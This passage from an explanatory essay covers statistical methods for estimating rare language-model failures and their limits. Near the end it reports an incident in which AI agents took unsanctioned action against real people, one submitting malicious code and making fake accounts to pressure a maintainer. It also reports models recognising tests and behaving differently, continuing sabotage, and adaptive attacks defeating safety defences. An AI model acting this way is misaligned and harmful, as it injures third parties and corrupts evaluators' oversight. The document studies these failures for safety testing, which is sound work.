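At low coverage, importance sampling gave estimates up to 77 times too low, or 11 times too high when one unusual failure dominated the estimate. Extrapolation was more accurate there because it depends only on the slope, but one of its estimates was still eight times too low. At high coverage, importance sampling was usually more accurate. A tester can't use coverage to choose between them, because computing it requires the direct count that the methods are meant to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning sign, though in the third row both were far too low.

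The method needs the token probabilities of both models, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model that returns only text. It also works only for failures that the fine-tuning suppressed. All the evidence comes from one base model and short pieces of code.

### When the judge raises false alarms

In most of the tests above, a program could detect failures almost perfectly by checking whether a token appeared, a sum was right or code passed a test. Liu and colleagues used a toxicity classifier instead, so their estimate measures how often the classifier labels a story toxic, whether or not a reader would agree.

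Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, worked out how such mistakes affect a measured rate. Their team at Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of what users see. Let $r$ be the share of real violations that the judge catches and $f$ the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is $p$, the judge reports

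$$p_J = r\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

The table applies this to a judge that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 0.1% of good answers.

| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flagged answers that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.9% |

In the last row, a million answers contain 10 real failures. The judge flags 9 of them along with 1,000 good answers, so the reported rate is about 100 times too high. If developers then cut the real failures from 10 to 1, the reported rate would fall only from 0.1009% to 0.1001%.

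False alarms may affect published figures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.17% of a model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest answers, more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Importance sampling and splitting cannot fix the problem, because they direct sampling towards whatever the judge flags. With this judge, they would mostly find false alarms.

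Statisticians have a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model judges. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{p_J-f}{r-f}.$$

This works well for common failures, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so even a small error in $f$ can exceed the failure rate being estimated. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within one in a million, which is a tenth of the true rate in the last row, people would have to check about a billion good answers. They could reach the same precision by judging about 10 million of the model's answers directly.

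Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a pass-or-fail test. They estimate $r$ and $f$ from a small set of human-labelled answers, then apply a stricter pass mark to a large set labelled by the judge. The fewer the human labels, the stricter the mark, and having the judge label more answers does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the small human-labelled set. Their main example uses 100 human labels to test whether a model fails less than 25% of the time, a far higher rate than one failure in 100,000.

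Checking only the flagged answers takes much less work. With the judge in the table and a true failure rate of 0.001%, the judge would have to score about 11 million answers to flag 100 real failures, and people would have to check about 11,000 flagged answers. Pinterest's team uses a limited form of this method. When it sees an unusual rise, experts review the flagged items that most affect it before the team accepts the rise as real.

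That removes false alarms but doesn't catch the failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on automated assistants that handle customer transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure.

With a judge like that, the measured failure rate can be zero even for a model that fails regularly, and scaling up zero to correct for missed failures still gives zero. Without human checks of how many failures the judge catches, 30,000 unflagged answers support no upper bound on the failure rate. If checks establish that it catches at least 20% of failures, those answers support an upper bound of 5 in 10,000, five times as high as with a perfect judge.

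## From a measured rate to real use, 2024 to 2026

Suppose a developer has an accurate estimate of how often a model fails, free of the judge's false alarms. In use the model may give billions of answers, so even a tiny failure probability matters. If each answer fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ answers is, as for the flight-control program,

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

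The table works this out for a failure probability of one in a million.

| Answers | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A model that fails a thousand times in a billion answers would almost certainly get a perfect score on a thousand-question benchmark.

To have a 95% chance of giving a billion answers without a failure, the model needs a failure probability of about $5\times10^{-11}$ or lower per answer. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about 58 billion tests without a failure, or 58 for each answer in use, and that ratio is the same for a deployment of any size. Plain testing can put an upper bound on the expected number of failures, but it can't realistically show that a large deployment will have none.

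### Failures that cluster on certain prompts

The formula holds if every answer responds to a fresh prompt drawn from the distribution of use, even for a model that always fails on some prompts and never on others. It stops holding when prompts repeat, as they do when many people ask the same thing. Let $p(x)$ be the failure probability on prompt $x$, with average $p$. If all $N$ answers respond to one randomly drawn prompt, the chance of at least one failure is

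$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p(x))^N\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N.$$

A model that always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest has a 63% chance of failing at least once over a million fresh prompts. If the model instead answers 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each, the chance drops to 0.1%, but any failing prompt produces 1,000 failures. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

Real failures do cluster on certain prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran two small open models on the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They collected 150 answers to each prompt, and another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. The last row of the table shows how many prompts would have produced at least one failure if all prompts had been equally risky.

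| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed | 7.5% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure | 1,554 | 290 |
| Expected number if all prompts were equally risky | 5,694 | about 3,490 |

### Which prompts to test again

A much smaller run, with five answers per prompt, gave nearly the same overall failure rates, but it found failures on only 771 prompts for Qwen and 84 for Gemma. A prompt with a 1% failure probability has about a 5% chance of producing at least one failure in five answers and a 78% chance in 150. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen gave five safe answers, 790 produced at least one failure in the longer run.

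Generating 150 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which clean prompts were worth testing further. They trained a classifier on the five-answer results, using each prompt's wording and meaning as inputs. Its training data excluded prompts with the same intent as those it had to rank.

For Qwen, the top-ranked tenth of the clean prompts (493 prompts) contained 201 hidden failures, compared with about 79 expected in a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 40, compared with about 21 in a random tenth. Much of the gain came from the fact that prompts similar to known failures tend to fail too. For Qwen, ranking by similarity alone found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random selection, while the classifier found 2.54 times as many.

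Three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth, so a low rank doesn't make a prompt safe, as Broadwater and Broadwater stress. The failure rate among the retested prompts also doesn't apply to the whole set, because those prompts were chosen for their high risk ranking. Some of the hidden failures may also be false alarms. A prompt counted as a failure if the judge flagged even one of its 150 answers, and in a check of 200 answers a human reviewer rejected about a fifth of the judge's failure labels.

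### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Retesting helps only with prompts that the tester already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger deployment would be. They work with the elicitation probability $p_E(x)$, the chance that an answer to prompt $x$ shows the unwanted behaviour. With one answer to each of $n$ prompts, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

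$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p_E(x_i)\big),$$

which allows every prompt its own probability. The largest values of $p_E$ often dominate this risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast those. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p_E)$, which rises as the probability rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds grows in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

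$$\psi(n)=c+d\ln n.$$

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts in the deployment.
4. Convert the score on the line back to a probability, $e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$.

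Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. If the straight-line trend holds, the magnitude shrinks by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in prompts.

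| Number of prompts | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 0.065 |

No prompt in this test is likely to fail in a few hundred attempts, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

### How far the forecasts were off

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base models. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Most forecasts were about the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because a single run of the model is enough to compute that probability. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

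The straight line's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Its estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. With 900 test prompts and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

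Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to the question a developer would ask. They sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. However, some of these probabilities were large, and a true probability near one half leaves less room for error than one near one in a billion. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of all attempts.

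The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend to billions of queries, but generating enough prompts to check this would have cost too much.

### When the straight line breaks

The line is fitted to only ten points, so a small change in them moves its far end a long way. In the worked example, suppose the one-in-1,000 value were about three times higher or lower than 0.0001. A line through the two measured points would then put the riskiest of 100,000 prompts at 0.064 or 0.003, a 22-fold difference. Fitting ten points reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts remain sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

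A more serious error occurs if the test hasn't reached the part of the distribution where the worst failures lie. A model might answer nearly all prompts safely but fail every time it sees one unusual phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million. The ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary prompts would not contain that phrase, and their scores could still appear to fall on a straight line.

The method also needs very small probabilities as input. A developer can compute the probability of a fixed sentence exactly, but has to sample answers to estimate how often a model gives harmful advice in any wording. With 100 answers per prompt, the estimate for a probability of one in 10,000 is usually zero.

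### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Jones and colleagues' forecasts come without a guarantee. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) aim more narrowly for a confidence interval on the failure rate under a distribution of prompts that the tester specifies exactly. Lumos is a programming language for writing such distributions. The tester describes the possible scenarios as a graph, a set of items joined by links. In one example, the items are harmful questions and the links join questions with similar meanings, so a random path through the graph makes a coherent conversation.

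The program draws parts of the graph independently, using probabilities the tester chose, and turns each part into a prompt, which can include images. The number of failures then gives a Clopper–Pearson interval.

Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenes of right turns in the rain. In another test, the small language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance, at 95% confidence, of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. For that test, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled prompts and used a separate program to bound the probability of a leak over all possible answers to each prompt.

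Chaudhary and colleagues call these results certificates, but the interval applies only to the distribution in the program. The driving result doesn't show how often the model would fail in use, since that depends on how often a car encounters such a scene.

A distribution of hostile prompts doesn't represent a hostile user either. A model certified to fail on at most 1% of those prompts may still fail every time on one prompt in 100, and an attacker who finds that prompt will keep using it.

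### A lower bound for a single prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found a way to prove a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The bound holds with certainty, so it has no confidence level.

All possible answers form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that an answer begins that way. Nazeri and colleagues assume that an answer which has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so a harmful opening counts with its whole probability. The search works as follows:

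1. Collect examples of harmful and harmless answers, and find the direction in the model's activations that separates them.
2. Start with an empty answer, and repeatedly pick the partial answer that combines a high probability with activations pointing in the harmful direction.
3. Add each of its most likely next tokens in turn.
4. If the result is harmful, add its probability to the running total and stop extending it. Otherwise keep it for later.

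The total never decreases and never exceeds the true probability $p$, because each part of it comes from a different harmful answer. A poor choice of direction slows the search, but the bound still holds.

Suppose the search has found two harmful openings, with probabilities of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, and complete harmless answers with a total probability of 0.3. Then $p$ is at least $2.5\times10^{-5}$. The other 70% or so is unexplored and could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so $p$ could be as high as about 0.7. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, because more searching can't reduce it, but it can never show that a model is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

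The published results have the same wide gap. The table gives two examples, both with a temperature of 1, a budget of 1,000 tokens, and a search limited to the ten most likely next tokens. The upper limits come from 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Model | Proven lower bound | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.052 |

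The upper limits are loose because 1,000 tokens allow very few complete answers. When no answers fail, the limit is 0.264 for 12 answers and 0.052 for about 70. A developer who wants evidence of safety needs the upper limit, and a larger sample would lower it quickly.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified as safe, which follows only if "safe" means zero probability of a harmful answer. At the Llama bound, a million repetitions of the prompt would have at least a 35% chance of producing a harmful answer, which may well matter. At the Phi-4 bound, the chance over as many repetitions is at least about two in 100 million. In several of the examples, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, regardless of the rest of the answer.

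### Users who try again

All these methods assume that prompts arrive from a fixed distribution. People don't behave that way, because they react to the answers they get.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model complies with 1% of those, so it fails in one answer out of 100,000. Now suppose that everyone who makes a harmful request keeps repeating it until the model complies, up to a limit of 100 attempts. They make about 63 attempts each on average, and 63% of them eventually succeed, up from 1%. Harmful requests now make up about 6% of the traffic, and the failure rate per answer is about 60 times higher, even though the model is the same.

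Repeating a request works only if the model's answers to it vary. If the model always refuses one wording, the user has to find another, and some users will search systematically.

### Attackers who adapt

Webb and colleagues had conceded that, for image classifiers, the number of failures may matter less once someone is choosing the inputs. Language models provide a large-scale example. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, and others to stop hostile text in a document or web page from taking control of a model. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

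Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Against two of them, a standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. In one comparison, the participants beat the defence in every scenario, while the fixed attacks had beaten it in none.

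The original figures could all have been accurate for the attacks tested. But as Gilmer and colleagues had explained, a failure rate measured on past inputs does not bound the failure rate against an attacker who adapts. Running more of the old prompts would only have narrowed the confidence interval around a rate that was no longer relevant.

The new figures don't measure how often the defences fail in real use either. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could succeed, so they ignored the resources an attack would take and how many users would attempt one. They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, because the test conditions differed.

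Some guarantees for defences have the same weakness, stated as an explicit assumption. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes the majority result. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change and may never reach zero. They replaced the assumption with a measured failure rate for the attack, and showed how to choose settings that stop a known kind of attack at least 95% of the time. The new guarantee is more realistic for the attacks they measured, but the rates come from two existing attack methods, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence while it runs.

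### When ordinary use changes

A measured failure rate can become outdated even if no one attacks the model. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) changed the layout of prompts or added typing errors and invisible characters, without changing the prompts' meaning. They focused on nine tasks where such changes lowered the performance of open models by more than 1%. On some other tasks, performance rose. A rate measured on tidy, uniform prompts may therefore be too high or too low for people who type carelessly, and it isn't obvious in advance which.

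New uses matter more than typing errors. If the test doesn't represent a share $s$ of use, and the model fails with probability $q$ in that share and $p$ in the rest, its failure probability in use is $(1-s)\,p+s\,q$. This is the same kind of weighted sum as the one for a program's operations.

If the test gives a $p$ of one in a million, and one request in 1,000 ($s$) is of a new kind on which the model fails 1% of the time ($q$), the true rate is about 11 in a million. More testing on the old distribution can't reduce $s\,q$. To support a claim of one in a million, the developer has to know that $s\,q$ is smaller than that, which is hard when the new requests are uses nobody has thought of.

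Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past queries or a small trial release, but note that such data can't reflect later changes. They also propose repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would catch gradual changes but could give the first warning of a catastrophic failure too late.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem while investigating an incident of its own. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes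 nine such runs, out of 43, to its model Mythos 5.

Nine of 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 10% to 36%. Every run used the same challenge under the same permissive conditions, so the interval applies only to further runs of that challenge under those conditions and cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary use.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had wrongly described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

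In the full technical account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report replaying this run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

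Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where their answers to questions stated that an attack would do harm. A developer who estimated the failure rate from those answers would have recorded few failures, so they are a poor substitute for measuring the failure rate during long tasks.

Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, made no attacks in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned a possible alignment test, and models generally held back after mentioning one. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement in newer models.

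### What recognition does to the numbers

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests and never fails in those. If it fails with probability $b$ otherwise, the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{test}}=(1-r)\,b.$$

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Researchers found this only by examining the model's internal activity. If $r$ were 0.29, the true rate would be 1.4 times the measured one, a small correction compared with the other uncertainties, but if $r$ were 0.99, it would be 100 times as high. A run of 30,000 tests without a failure would then contain only about 300 informative tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

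Even this correction works only if the unrecognised tests resemble real use. The tests that tempt models most to misbehave may also look the most artificial, in which case the unrecognised ones are too mild. In a separate set of tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advised caution about all these results because models increasingly recognise tests.

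Recognising a test can also raise the measured failure rate. A model may take harmful actions because it has concluded that nobody real is involved. Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion about a real person, so such failures are not necessarily products of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

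### Where worst-case testing has the same problems

A proof that no allowed input causes a failure would hold for any number of queries, and a persistent user or adaptive attacker could get around it only with an input outside the allowed set. But Chaudhary and colleagues point out that the methods for proving this about smaller networks don't scale to modern language models. In practice, worst-case testing of these models therefore means trying attacks.

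A weak attack misleads in the same way as an unrepresentative sample. Nasr and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often used attacks that had little computing power or were designed for other systems. Jones and colleagues note that an attack that optimises over one kind of input will miss failures that arise from another, and may find failures too rare to occur in practice.

Changes in how people use a model affect both failure-rate tests and worst-case attacks, because testers must choose an input distribution for the first and decide which inputs to allow for the second. A model's ability to detect tests also affects both. An attack may fail because the model withstood it or because the model detected the test. A successful attack is firmer evidence, since it shows that the failure can happen, at least under the conditions of the test.

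Language models sample their answers at random, which complicates worst-case testing in a way that doesn't arise with image classifiers. Almost any text has some positive probability, so almost every model can fail, even if the probability is only $10^{-14}$. A useful worst-case test therefore has to search for the prompt with the highest failure probability, and for most kinds of failure, measuring that probability takes repeated sampling.
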